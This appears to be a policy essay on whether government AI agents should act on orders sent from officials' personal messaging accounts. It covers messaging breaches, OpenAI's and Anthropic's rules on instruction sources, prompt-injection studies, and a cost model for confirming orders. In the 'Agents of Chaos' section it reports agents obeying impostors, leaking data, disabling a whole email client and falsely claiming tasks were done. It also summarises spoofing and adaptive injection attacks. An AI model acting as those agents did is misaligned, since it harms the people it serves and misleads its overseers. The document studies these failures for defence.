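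Iranian hackers reportedly got into Wiles's email account while she was helping to run Trump's 2024 presidential campaign and did not yet hold office. Iran also stole internal campaign documents that year, including a dossier on JD Vance. People keep their old accounts and contacts when they enter government, so someone who broke into an account earlier may already have contact details for a new official's staff and colleagues.

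### The TeleMessage breach

Several US government agencies used TeleMessage, the archiving version of Signal that Waltz had on his phone. A Reuters photograph of his screen at a cabinet meeting in April 2025 showed conversations with Vance, Rubio and Gabbard.

TeleMessage advertised end-to-end encryption from the phone to the customer's archive. But Micah Lee examined the app's published code in *Despite misleading marketing, Israeli company TeleMessage, used by Trump officials* (2025) and found that the app sent readable copies of messages to TeleMessage's own server on the way. NIST's *CVE-2025-47729* (2025), an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, confirms that the server held readable copies, contrary to the company's documentation.

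Lee also found that ordinary Signal users could not tell when they were talking to someone on the archiving version. A conversation between a person on genuine Signal and one trusted official could therefore still end up on TeleMessage's server.

At least two hackers broke into the company's systems within days of the photograph. One told reporters that the break-in took about 15 to 20 minutes, according to a letter from Senator Ron Wyden (Senate Finance Committee, 2025). TeleMessage suspended the service on 5 May, and CISA later recommended that customers stop using it unless the company explained how to use it safely.

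Reuters reviewed part of the stolen data and identified more than 60 government users, including diplomats, customs officers, Secret Service members and at least one White House employee. The messages covered roughly one day. Reuters said in an article carried by The Jerusalem Post that it had found no chats by Waltz or cabinet members and nothing clearly sensitive, though some groups discussed senior officials' travel.

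A breach may expose more than the contents of the messages. Jake Williams, a former National Security Agency specialist, told Reuters that a record of who talked to whom, and when, was extremely valuable to a foreign intelligence service. Such a record would also help an impostor decide whom to impersonate and whom to contact.

Wyden blamed the company for a dangerous design, but he also acknowledged that it is hard for any company to add a central message archive to Signal without weakening the app's security. Signal's designers built it for people who don't want such an archive.

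### Are official systems safer?

TeleMessage is an awkward example to use against personal channels because government agencies had paid for the service. Hackers have also broken into plainly official systems. In 2025 a hacker used stolen login details to enter the network of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), stayed for several months and took information about staff, according to Bloomberg's *FEMA, Customs and Border Protection Staff Data Stolen in Breach* (2025).

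France built its own messaging service, Tchap, for government staff. *French government internal messaging tool Tchap hit by data breach* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported in June 2026 that a criminal claimed to have stolen gigabytes of sensitive data from it. Investigators did not yet know whether the intruder had taken anything. That November, a cyberattack on the European Commission disabled its systems for pay, leave and working hours, and may have exposed employees' personal data.

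CISA recommended encrypted apps to senior American officials in late 2024, and its 2026 announcement with the FBI still described the encryption as effective. Several European agencies, however, have advised governments against using WhatsApp and Signal for official communication. The two kinds of advice are compatible, because an encrypted app protects a conversation much better than an ordinary text message does but is still a poor way to prove that an order comes from a minister.

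These cases don't show whether hackers compromise officials' personal accounts more often than their official ones. The FBI and CISA counted thousands of stolen accounts, but did not say how many belonged to serving officials or how many officials use the apps. The Pentagon's intelligence and security office has refused to measure such use in its own department. Without those numbers, nobody can estimate from the warnings how likely an official's personal account is to be compromised.

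A count of known breaches probably understates the danger to personal accounts, because governments monitor their own networks more closely than their employees' phones. The Department of Homeland Security discovered the intruder at FEMA after months, but the FBI could never determine whether anyone had broken into Clinton's server. However, a breach of an official system can expose thousands of people at once.

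The evidence more clearly supports using official accounts for authentication. The impostors posing as Rubio and Wiles relied on people believing that a senior official would write from an unfamiliar account. If officials gave instructions only from accounts in the government directory, staff could ignore or report such messages. Someone could still steal an official account, but the ministry can lock it as soon as someone notices the theft, which it can't do with a minister's own Signal account.

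## How current AI systems treat the source of an instruction

Suppose the transport ministry assigns the finance director's routine payments to an AI agent. The agent reads the department's mail, checks invoices and tells the bank what to pay. It then comes across the message "Stop Friday's payment to the port contractor." The finance director would at least know which phone or computer the message had arrived on. The agent has only the information that the ministry's software passes to it, and much of that comes from people outside the ministry.

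### How text reaches the model

The ministry's agent consists of a language model and software that feeds it text and carries out the actions it chooses. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, describe the usual sequence. The text begins with a system prompt, in which the organisation that built the agent describes its job, limits and tools. The user's request comes next. If the model chooses to open a mailbox, the software opens it and adds the emails to the same text. The model then rereads all the text and chooses its next step, and repeats this until it has finished the task.

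Ordinary software keeps its instructions separate from the data it processes, so a mail program can display the words "delete all files" without deleting anything. Language models have no such enforced separation. In an attack called prompt injection, someone hides an instruction in an email or web page, hoping the model will treat it as an order from its user.

The software labels each piece of text with its source. OpenAI's models, for example, receive a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role such as "developer", "user" or "tool". The application assigns these roles, and the model cannot change them. But the model must still learn what the labels mean and follow them even when a well-written email seems to warrant an exception.

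Companies train models to do this by giving them examples in which, say, a web page's instructions contradict the user's, and rewarding them for following the user's. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes training a separate model to attack the company's other models so that the company could find and fix weaknesses before release. Such training makes a model more likely to follow the right source but cannot guarantee that it will.

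### OpenAI's chain of command

OpenAI publishes its ranking of sources in the Model Spec, a long description of how it wants its models to behave. The edition that OpenAI (2025) released in October of that year has these levels, from highest to lowest:

- Root: rules that only the Model Spec can set and nobody can override.
- System: rules that OpenAI sets and can vary between products.
- Developer: instructions from the customer who builds an application on the model, which here would be the ministry.
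- User: requests from whoever is using the application.
- Guideline: default behaviour that the context can override.
- No authority: quoted text, attached files, whatever the model's tools bring back, and the model's own earlier messages.

An instruction from a higher level of authority overrides one from a lower level, and a later instruction replaces an earlier one at the same level. Text with no authority counts as information, even if it is phrased as a command. It can gain authority only if someone higher up delegates authority to it.

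In one example, a user asks the model to follow the security instructions on the company's internal wiki. An intruder has altered the page to include instructions to turn off two-factor authentication and give outside accounts administrative access. The user delegated authority to the page, but OpenAI wants the model to stop and ask whether the user really wants these changes. More generally, the model should ask before taking any action that could cause harm when it is unclear where the instruction came from.

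OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains why the company ranks instructions. If OpenAI trained models to obey only the instructions it considered good for society, it would be settling moral questions for everyone who used them. It also notes that a model can rely only on what it observes in the current interaction, and rarely knows the user's full situation. A model can follow a rule based on which input field an instruction arrived in, even if it cannot identify the sender.

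OpenAI has since revised the Model Spec, most recently on 29 October 2026, when it reorganised the guidance around five values, with being faithful to human intent as the foundation (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI still sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both.

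Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions of the spec and found the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged". The new version adds that models should not get around a restriction by delegating the forbidden task. It also moves the rule on controlling side effects from the root level to the user level, so users can explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regretted this change but noted that it might make little practical difference.

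The new edition of OpenAI's Model Spec also covers how a model should use memories and other background information. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, reports that inferred preferences must never outrank explicit instructions at the same or a higher level. One example describes an agent that pays invoices automatically but asks first if the payee's bank details have changed. This is a sensible rule for a payments agent because it applies however convincing the sender seems, so the agent does not have to recognise an impostor.

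### Anthropic's principals

Anthropic published its current rules for Claude, *Claude's constitution*, in January 2026. The document is written mainly for Claude, and Anthropic uses it in training. It recognises three kinds of principal: Anthropic, operators and users. An operator is a company or person who builds a service on Claude, usually by writing the system prompt. Claude should treat an operator somewhat like a fairly trusted employer, and a user somewhat like a fairly trusted adult member of the public.

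A person's role in the conversation determines whether they are an operator or a user. A ministry's technology chief is an operator when writing the system prompt and a user when asking the finished agent a question. An Anthropic employee who writes a system prompt is also an operator, and does not speak for the company in that role.

Other people in a conversation, other AI agents, documents and search results are not principals. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should take that fact into account when working out what its principals want, rather than simply follow the instructions. If the finance director shows Claude the minister's WhatsApp message, Claude can treat it as evidence that the minister wants the payment stopped, but the finance director decides whether to act on it.

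Anthropic also tells Claude to be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic. If a user's message includes text that is supposedly from the operator, Claude should generally give that text no more than a user's level of trust unless something confirms its source. Claude can be less wary when the unverified instruction is to be more careful. That exception works well when a chatbot is told to stop swearing, but it is harder to apply to an instruction to stop a payment, which looks careful but could leave a contractor unable to pay its staff.

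When an AI agent relays an approval that it had no power to give, Claude should treat the message as a report that somebody approved, not as the approval itself. This rule would have been useful in the Signal chat on the Yemen strikes, where a secondhand report of the president's decision ended the argument.

In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany complains that the section on Anthropic's more specific guidelines is very brief and that their ranking among themselves is unclear. A government has a further reason to want that detail, because the constitution covers Claude's general-access models and a version made for specialised government work might follow somewhat different rules.

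### Where a minister fits

Both companies attach authority largely to a role in the deployment, such as writing the system prompt or using the chat window. "Minister" is not one of these roles. How much authority the port order carries therefore depends mostly on how the ministry's engineers have connected the agent:

| How the order reaches the agent | Under OpenAI's rules | Under Anthropic's rules |
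|---|---|---|
| The ministry writes it into the system prompt | Developer instruction | Operator instruction |
| Someone types it into the agent's chat window | User instruction | User instruction |
| The agent finds it in an email or WhatsApp thread it has opened | Information, unless someone delegates authority to it | Information for the agent to weigh |
| The ministry has connected a WhatsApp number as a chat window | User instruction, whoever is writing | User instruction, whoever is writing |

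The same message from the same phone could fall under either of the last two rows. If the agent reads the WhatsApp thread through a tool, the order has no authority of its own. If an engineer has set up WhatsApp as another way to talk to the agent, the order carries a user's authority, and so would an order from an impostor who got access to the chat.

The ranking does not cover seniority among users either. Suppose the minister tells the agent to stop the payment, and an hour later a junior clerk tells it in the same conversation to pay. Under a literal reading of OpenAI's rules, the clerk's instruction overrides the minister's because it came later at the same level. A capable model would probably notice the conflict and ask, but it would rely on its general knowledge of how ministries work.

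The ministry can fill this gap. Anthropic expressly lets an operator give users authority over different matters, such as one person over a project's design and another over its resources. The ministry could give a similar instruction at OpenAI's developer level. This division closely resembles Weber's fixed areas of responsibility, except that the ministry has to write them down for the agent, which would otherwise have to guess who has authority over what.

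One example in the 2025 edition of OpenAI's rules distinguishes a public official's office from the person who holds it. A user asks how to contact the mayor of Toronto. The model should give the office's phone number and email address but refuse to give the mayor's personal mobile number, to protect her privacy. OpenAI does not discuss what the model should do if a message arrives from that mobile number.

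Anthropic's constitution for Claude applies the legal distinction between an office and its holder to the company itself. It gives the final say on safety questions to Anthropic's official decision-making processes. If a person or group inside Anthropic tried to bypass those processes to control Claude, Claude should not treat them as legitimate principals, however senior they were. Anthropic has not set out an equivalent rule for a minister who bypasses a ministry's procedures, though Claude might infer one.

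A government that buys one of these models also gets its ranking of whose instructions take priority, in which the engineer who writes the system prompt outranks the minister who uses the finished agent. Still, it would be unfair to expect either company to write constitutional law for every country, because a finance director's power to stop a payment, for example, depends on local statutes, contracts and delegations that an AI company cannot know.

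### Agents of Chaos

An AI system can follow written rules more easily when only one person gives it instructions, in a single chat window. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents email accounts and put them in group chats with people who had different rights over the agents. Twenty AI researchers then spent two weeks using the agents and trying to make them fail.

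The study names six agents. Four ran on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each could run commands on its own virtual machine and had long-term memory stored in files. Each also had an owner, who had set it up and could change or withdraw its permissions. The agents took most of their instructions through Discord, a group-chat service, where other people could also write to them.

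In the best test of identity, an impostor on Discord used the name of an AI agent's owner. The agent rejected the impostor in one channel but accepted them as its owner when they opened a new private channel with it under the same name.

Discord users, like Signal users, can choose their display names, but a Discord account keeps the same ID number when its name changes, so the agent had better evidence of identity than the name. It had already caught this impostor once, but that seems not to have affected its response in a new conversation. People make similar mistakes, as some of those contacted by the Susie Wiles impersonator did. But a senator's assistant who catches an impostor will usually remember it the next day, even if the impostor switches apps.

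Shapira and colleagues also document agents following instructions from non-owners who were not impersonating anyone, and disclosing sensitive information. In another case, an agent trying to protect confidential information had no tool for deleting an email, so it disabled its whole email client. It did not reliably check that the information was gone. In several cases, agents reported finishing a task when the state of the system showed they had not. Such an agent could cause problems for a ministry even if every order were genuine. For example, it might tell the finance director that a payment had been stopped while the bank was still sending the money.

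Other attempts failed. Agents refused to help forge the sender of an email, resisted a social-engineering attempt and would not tamper with data by editing files directly. One pair of agents shared information about a suspicious request. These refusals suggest that the agents did not ignore identity altogether, but their resistance was inconsistent. In a payments system, that inconsistency may be more dangerous than it appears, because an attacker can keep trying.

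The study was an exploratory search for failures. One clear case can prove that a weakness exists, but eleven cannot establish how often an ordinary agent would fail. The setup was also unusually permissive, since the agents could change their own operating instructions and use their tools without restriction. A ministry would presumably impose tighter controls. The agents also ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework whose scheduled tasks often failed during the study. Newer models have replaced both of those tested, but the researchers' warning that "displayed identity should not be conflated with verified authority" applies to them all.

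### Measuring the mistakes

In a larger test, *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) used 4,200 pairs of work emails that were identical except for one clause. In one version, the sender claimed that the assistant already had authority to reply, for example under company policy, while in the other the sender only said that an automatic reply would be fine.

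The researchers gave the emails to an assistant whose user had asked only for a summary, so it should not have replied to any of them. Llama 3.3, an open model from 2024, replied to 54.0% of the emails that falsely claimed authority and 49.8% of those that did not claim it, a difference of only about four percentage points. The larger problem was that the model often acted on a stranger's suggestion even without a claim of authority. A version of Llama specially trained to resist prompt injection did worse, replying to more than 85% of both kinds.

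When a message contained several requests, agents sometimes treated authority for one as covering the next, in up to 65% of cases. For example, a minister entitled to approve a travel claim might add a line about the port contractor, and the agent might treat both as approved. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also found that agents were more likely to go along with requests outside their remit when they had little history with the people involved, which is consistent with the impostor's success in a new private channel.

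A model sometimes misidentifies the sender even though the mail system has recorded it correctly. Choi and colleagues showed that an attacker who controls only the body of a message can make a model misread the details around it, including who wrote it. For one common data format, such attacks succeeded 31.3% to 43.3% of the time across six models. In one demonstration, coding agents mistook a public comment for one by a project's maintainer, the person in charge of its code, and ran harmful commands. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the problems.

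The best defences against planted instructions cut the success of ordinary prompt injection to below 1%, but attacks that misrepresented trusted details still succeeded up to half the time. So a model with these defences can refuse to follow instructions planted in an email and still be wrong about who sent it.

Developers' own scores look much better. According to Cross (2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*), OpenAI reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99% against direct attempts to overturn its ranking of instructions and 97.13% against instructions planted in outside material. If those scores are the share of attacks resisted, about 1 in 10,000 direct attacks and 287 in 10,000 indirect ones get through. The minister's WhatsApp message would usually reach an agent indirectly.

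High scores on a fixed set of attacks can also mislead. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested an email assistant that fell for fewer than 1% of their standard messages, but an attack that kept adapting the context it presented to the assistant succeeded 96.7% of the time. Real attackers also adapt, though they seldom get as many attempts or as much information about the results.

Tests of whole rulebooks also find that models don't fully comply. *SpecEval* (2025) checked 16 models from six developers against the developers' own published rules, using the developers' own models as judges, and found shortfalls of up to 20%. OpenAI put its later GPT-5 models' compliance with the Model Spec in the mid-to-high 80 per cent range. OpenAI's test covered only text conversations, not agents, which can move money by mistake.

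Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian think no fixed rule can remove the problem. Their example is an emailed request for a travel refund, with a note saying that the head of department has approved it. If an agent ignores all such notes, it will refuse refunds that really were approved, but if it believes them all, it will pay fraudsters. The argument is convincing when the agent has only the email, but weaker if the agent can check the approval in a system the sender cannot change.

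Some companies have started putting a check outside the model's main reasoning. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes always-on agents that work under rules set by the user and go through a separate check before they act. Such a check can catch an action the user never allowed, but it can't determine whether the minister has the authority to stop a payment unless someone has given it that information.

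### What a verified identity proves

Engineers already have good ways for programs to identify themselves, such as digital credentials that other computers verify. A credential can also limit what a program may do. In the *Agents of Chaos* setup, an owner could use OAuth to let an agent read a Google calendar but not change it. OAuth is a widely used standard for giving a program limited access to an account without handing over the password.

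In February 2026, NIST, the US government's standards institute, announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative. Shapira and colleagues note that its priorities for standards include agent identity, authorisation and security. Common standards would help a bank confirm that a request came from the transport ministry's agent rather than a copy run by a thief. They could also let the ministry authorise its agent to pause payments but not redirect them, and revoke that authority quickly if something went wrong.

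An agent's identity does not show who asked it to act. If the port contractor's rival tricks the ministry's agent into stopping the payment, the bank sees a valid credential and a request within the agent's limits. Computer scientists call an agent in this position a confused deputy, meaning a program that uses its legitimate access for someone who has none. The bank could detect this only if the request also carried reliable information about the person behind it.

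Verifying the person helps, and a digital signature is much harder to fake than a display name or a voice. But the signature proves only that someone used the minister's signing key. Someone else may have been holding the device or held the office that afternoon, or the words may not have been meant as an order. President Biden could still have proved his identity during the 85 minutes when Kamala Harris held his powers. Verifying authorship would not have helped with Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic either, because nobody doubted that he had written it.

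A staff directory can link the minister's signature to the minister's title, but the power to stop this payment may come from a budget law, a clause in the port contract or a letter delegating the decision to a deputy. An identity system contains those documents only if the ministry adds them, and someone has to update the entry when the contract changes or the deputy leaves.

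## Whether a government AI should act on a message from a personal channel

Suppose the transport ministry also uses an AI agent to manage its emergency supplies. The agent releases stock from depots, assigns lorries and tells drivers where to go. One evening, with a storm on the way, forty generators are due to leave for a hospital in the south. At nine, the agent receives a WhatsApp message from the minister's private number: "Send tonight's generators to the northern depot instead."

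The agent could refuse because the order did not come through the ministry's systems. It could obey once it is certain the minister sent it. It could treat the message as a sign that the minister may want a diversion, and confirm this through another channel before moving anything. Or it could disregard the channel and consider only whether the minister could lawfully order the diversion.

Legal scholars have defended something close to the test of lawfulness, and a few have written about people approving an agent's actions through messaging apps. That literature is not the source of the comparison of the four answers, the calculation of their costs, or any argument for or against them that isn't attributed to a named author.

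### Official channels only

A rule against acting outside official channels is simple enough for ordinary software to enforce. The depot's stock system could reject any diversion that lacked a ministry order number, so the ministry would not have to trust a language model to judge the message. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, favour limits of this general kind, though they do not discuss personal channels. They would control an agent partly through the interfaces that connect it to other software, and say this arguably works better than the penalties that discipline a human agent.

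The rule would also make forged orders easier to spot, because ministers who know that the AI never acts on WhatsApp orders will stop sending them. If the rule had an exception, an impostor could forge a message to fit it.

The main objection is that the agent would ignore true and urgent information. If the minister had written that the bridge on the southern road was down, an agent that ignored the message would send forty generators towards it. The rule is also often stricter than the law. The Ninth Circuit found that an official can exercise real authority on a page the government does not own, and the Pentagon allows outside apps in some emergencies. An agent that treated every private message as void would sometimes disobey a valid order, probably when the order mattered most.

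The ministry could soften the rule by separating information from instructions. The agent could then learn about the bridge from anyone, check traffic data and hold the lorries under its existing power to choose safe routes. That seems sensible, but the agent would then be checking the message instead of ignoring it.

### Acting once the sender's identity is certain

If the minister has the power to divert the generators, it seems odd for software to refuse the order because of the app used to send it. Most messages from the minister's phone come from the minister. If that phone held a registered signing key, the agent could verify an order in a second at any hour, without waking a duty officer. Speed was also the most common reason officials gave for using private channels.

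Some commercial products already let people approve an agent's actions in a chat. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, describe a link between the messaging service Slack and Nvidia software that confines AI agents. When an agent requests more permissions, a team member can approve or reject the request in Slack, and the same process could use Teams, Telegram or WhatsApp. They think this may be adequate for a low-risk act inside one organisation whose approvers stay within their authority. For riskier acts, a click of approval does not establish whether the approver had that authority, whether the act binds the organisation, or whether an outsider can rely on it.

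The main weakness of relying on identity is that a genuine sender may lack the authority to give the order. The minister may really have sent a message about hospital supplies, but an emergency law may put a relief coordinator in charge of them once a storm warning is in force.

An agent that checks only who is giving an order will also carry out that person's unlawful orders. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) calls such agents "AI henchmen". Human staff may hesitate over an illegal order because they fear prosecution or a lawsuit, but an AI agent can't be imprisoned. The paper adds that a would-be dictator needs soldiers, police and civil servants to cooperate, and some of them might refuse. Replacing them with obedient agents would weaken that protection. The paper cites *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report from the research group Forethought on how a small group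 could use AI to seize power. An agent built to obey one person would treat an order to help with a coup the same way as a far less serious one, such as a late-night order to divert generators.

A less dramatic problem is loyalty. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) describes a hypothetical shopping agent that finds an item for $425 but buys it for $450, because the company running the agent has a deal with the more expensive seller. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty. In a ministry, the officeholder's interests may conflict with those of the office. If the northern depot is in the minister's constituency and an election is near, an agent loyal to the ministry rather than the minister would have a reason to ask somebody before helping.

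### Treating the message as notice

The agent could tell the minister it has received the request, then confirm the order by ringing the minister's office on the number in the ministry's directory. It would also look up who has the power to move hospital supplies. Foreign ministers made a similar check when they rang the State Department to ask whether Marco Rubio had really texted them.

Confirming the order gives the ministry a chance to catch an impostor without losing whatever is useful in the message. It can also bring the order into an official system, where other people can find it. If the order is genuine and valid, the minister still gets the diversion, usually within minutes.

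But an agent that confirmed everything would be useless. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) asks when and how often an agent should seek its user's consent. Agency law partly answers this with implied authority, which covers what an agent reasonably understands to be part of the job. Riedl and Desai give the example of someone told to send a document overnight, who can normally choose the carrier. If the limit is $100, paying $95 for a more reliable service is probably within the agent's authority, but paying $150 is not. By the same reasoning, the logistics agent could move a lorry to a drier road without asking, but taking generators away from a hospital because of a WhatsApp message would go well beyond its implied authority.

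The more serious objection is that people may stop reading the requests. Blycha and colleagues note that reviewers who face many decisions get tired and can end up approving by reflex. An attacker could exploit this by sending twenty harmless diversions and then a harmful one. Blycha and colleagues would respond to a flood of requests by narrowing what the agent may do or requiring a second approver. They would also make each approval cover only the exact act described, so a "yes" to moving forty generators would not let the agent redirect the next night's fuel.

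### Judging only whether the order is lawful

O'Keefe and colleagues make the fullest case for law-following agents, arguing that agents in high-stakes settings such as government should be loyal to their principals but refuse to take illegal actions for them. They also argue that the law should place duties on the agents directly and keep agents that have not been shown to follow the law out of some government roles, just as it bars people with certain convictions from some jobs. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose that governments verify that agents follow the law before giving them power, including by checking that they obey it when instructed not to.

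Riedl and Desai write that a principal's authority never overrides the law. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, uses "legal alignment" for the wider project of designing AI systems to follow legal rules, principles and methods.

None of these scholars says that an agent should consider only whether an order is lawful and disregard the channel. That stronger position is appealing because it focuses on the minister's powers. An official account does not give a minister the power to move the generators, and if the minister already has that power, the use of WhatsApp seems a poor reason to leave them where they are.

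An order's lawfulness often depends on who gave it. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a prisoner who will suffer permanent damage to their eyesight without a daily dose of medicine. The warden, angry with the prisoner, forges a note from the prison physician telling the pharmacist to stop the doses. They use the story to show a gap in liability, because the prisoner could sue a human warden but would have no redress if an AI warden did the same thing.

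The story also creates a problem for the pharmacist, which the paper does not discuss. A law-following AI agent in the pharmacy might find nothing wrong with the note, because physicians are allowed to stop a medicine. The order is unlawful because the physician did not write it, and the agent could discover this only by asking the physician. Here, the agent must authenticate the order before it can judge whether it is lawful.

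The law may also be unclear. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that an agent relying on its own legal reasoning could act on radically unorthodox conclusions. They consider having it predict what a court would decide, but courts are unlikely ever to consider many of the rules that bind the executive branch. They also leave open which laws an agent should have to follow, and how rigorously. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarises discussions among more than forty scholars without trying to state a consensus. A ministry that deployed such an agent now would have to settle many of these questions for itself.

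### What it costs to wait

A simple calculation helps with the choice between acting at once and confirming first. Let *p* be the chance that the message is genuine, *L* the loss from acting on a false message, and *D* the loss from delaying a true one. If the agent acts at once, it causes a loss only when the message is false, so the expected loss is (1 − *p*)*L*. If it confirms first, and confirming always exposes a false message, it causes a loss only when the message is true, so the expected loss is *pD*. Confirming is therefore better when:

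*pD* < (1 − *p*)*L*

Suppose the agent is 98% sure that the minister sent the message. Acting on a false order would leave the hospital without backup power during a storm, a loss of 1,000. Delaying a true order by a few minutes to confirm it would be a loss of 5. Acting at once has an expected loss of 0.02 × 1,000, or 20, while confirming first has an expected loss of 0.98 × 5, or 4.9. The agent should therefore confirm, even though the message is almost certainly genuine. With these losses, acting at once would be better only if the agent were more than about 99.5% sure.

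Acting at once is better, however, when the request is small and the agent can easily reverse it. Suppose the minister asks the agent to park a spare lorry at the northern depot overnight. If the message is false, a driver has wasted a trip and the lorry can come back in the morning, so *L* might be 20. The expected loss from acting falls to 0.4, while the expected loss from confirming is still 4.9. When *p* is 0.98 and *D* is 5, acting at once is better if *L* is below 245.

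| Request | *p* | *L* | *D* | Expected loss from acting at once | Expected loss from confirming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divert the generators | 0.98 | 1,000 | 5 | 20 | 4.9 |
| Park a spare lorry up north | 0.98 | 20 | 5 | 0.4 | 4.9 |
| Divert the generators before a road floods | 0.98 | 1,000 | 100 | 20 | 98 |
| The same urgent request from an unfamiliar number | 0.80 | 1,000 | 100 | 200 | 80 |

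These numbers are invented, and a real ministry would find them hard to estimate. It could still use the comparison to sort its agent's tasks in advance by how much harm a mistake would do and whether anyone could undo it. It should also limit the total of small requests the agent carries out unchecked, because an attacker who learned of the practice could send fifty in a night.

The formula also overstates the value of confirmation by assuming that it always works. If it catches only a share *c* of false messages, the expected loss from confirming becomes *pD* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)*L*. In the generator case, the expected loss without checking is 20. A check that catches half of false messages lowers it to 14.9, but one that catches a fifth raises it to 20.9. A check could be that weak if the agent sends its question to the minister's email and the thief who has the phone can read that too.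 A second channel is useful only if someone who controls the first is unlikely to control the second as well.

The agent can often reduce the delay caused by waiting for confirmation. Drivers need time to load forty generators, wherever the lorries are going. While they load, the agent can plan the northern route and try to reach the minister's office, so that seeking confirmation doesn't hold up the delivery. If nobody has confirmed the message by the time the lorries are ready, they should normally go to the hospital, because that was the destination in the last order the ministry knows to be valid.

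### A message that is certainly genuine

The formula measures only the risk that the message is false. If a duty officer watches the minister type the message, *p* is 1, the expected loss from acting is zero, and the formula favours acting at once, even though the minister may lack actual authority over the generators and the ministry may end up with no record of the order.

Adding the probability that the order is lawful to the formula might help the agent decide how much time to spend checking, but it is a bad way to decide whether to obey. An agent that decided this way would carry out a probably unlawful order whenever the expected benefit was large enough. O'Keefe and colleagues compare their AI henchmen to the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes's "bad man", who cares about the law only because of what may happen to him if he breaks it. They want agents that behave as if the law were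 binding. In the generator case, the agent should look up the power in the ministry's list of delegations, and ask a duty officer or lawyer if the power is not listed.

Outsiders also need to know whose order it is. Riedl and Desai point out that people who deal with an agent need to identify its principal before they decide whether to do business. A haulage company that sends extra lorries north at midnight will want to know whether it is working for the ministry or doing the minister a favour. If the minister lacked the authority to order the lorries, the company may have trouble getting the ministry to pay.

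The record matters because the minister's chat may have deleted the order by the time the hospital asks why its generators never arrived. Blycha and colleagues describe a similar risk with approvals in Slack. The app stores an approval separately from the permissions that the approval changed, so once people edit or delete messages, the surviving evidence may no longer match what the software did.

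### Emergencies and failed networks

Emergencies are the best argument for letting an agent act on a message from a private phone. If the northern road will flood within the hour, the harm from delay may be 100 instead of 5, which would make acting at once the better choice in the table. But an impostor can also claim that a request is urgent. The agent should therefore estimate the harm from delay using evidence the sender does not control, such as river gauges, road closures and the stock at each depot.

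That evidence may give the agent all the authority it needs. If the ministry's standing orders let it reroute supplies around a flood, it can act under those orders and treat the minister's message as a useful tip, without first deciding whether the message is genuine.

A failure of the ministry's own network is a harder case, because an agent that accepts orders only through official channels would then have no orders to follow. The failure may also be deliberate, since someone planning to send a false order has a good reason to disable the system that would expose it. The ministry should choose a fallback in advance, such as a satellite phone in the minister's office and a duty officer in another building.

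Blycha and colleagues propose a more ambitious version of this idea. A responsible person would write down in advance what an agent may do, in a legal document that software can also apply as a set of rules. Separate software would check each act against the rules before it happened, and would refer some acts to a named human. In one fictional example, a search-and-rescue drone loses radio contact in the mountains. It still carries its rules, and its authority still ends at the limits of the mission plan.

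A logistics agent could work similarly. During a network failure, for example, it might move up to ten generators between hospitals over 12 hours if two named officers agree. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that people who write rules in advance can leave out something that turns out to matter. They have not yet measured how much harm their system would prevent, but plan to do so with simulations.

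### A public post by a head of government

Suppose the prime minister posts on a well-known social-media account, "All emergency generators go north tonight." Thousands of people have seen the post, so the record is less likely to be lost. The account is probably genuine, and a prime minister may well have authority over the government's supplies.

The agent still doesn't know which ministries the prime minister wants to act, whether hospitals are exempt or what to do with generators already on the road. Senior American officers waited for formal guidance when President Trump announced a personnel policy on Twitter, and an agent has at least as much reason to wait. It should alert the minister's office to the post, list the generators it could move and ask for an order. The office can then work out what the prime minister wants from this ministry.

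Orders in public posts are more dangerous when agents act on them than when people do, because agents act faster. When Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude, even the quickest took hours, and some asked which work depended on it. Agents in fifty public bodies could all obey a post within seconds, before the prime minister's staff noticed a typing error or a stolen password. Neighbouring bodies can lend generators to one that misdirects its own, but not if all fifty make the same mistake. Confirming the order would also take little effort, because one clear statement from the prime minister's office would answer all fifty agents.

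### An official channel in the wrong hands

The order might instead come from the minister's official account, in the correct format and with a valid signature, but be sent by a thief who has taken the minister's unlocked laptop. Or the minister might send it after losing the job but before anyone has closed the account. A rule of trusting official channels would let both orders through. So would an identity check, because the thief has the minister's credentials and the former minister is the person they were issued to.

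The agent would catch these orders only if it also confirmed some that arrive through official channels. Whether it confirms an order should therefore depend mainly on the possible harm, and the channel should count as evidence of whether the order is genuine. Suppose an official account raises *p*, the probability that the order is genuine, to 0.998. The agent could then divert the generators without confirming, because the expected loss is 2 if it acts immediately and about 5 if it confirms first. If a false order would do ten times as much damage, the expected loss from acting immediately would be 20, and the agent should confirm even an order from the official account.

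For the most dangerous acts, Blycha and colleagues suggest requiring approval from several officers through separately run systems, so that nobody can authorise the act with a single stolen credential. They propose this for military force, but a ministry could also use it for emptying a national stockpile. It slows the decision, and it fails if the officers are all dishonest or approve whatever the minister wants. The agent also needs some test of lawfulness, because confirming an order doesn't help when the real officeholder is abusing a real power, as the prison warden might.

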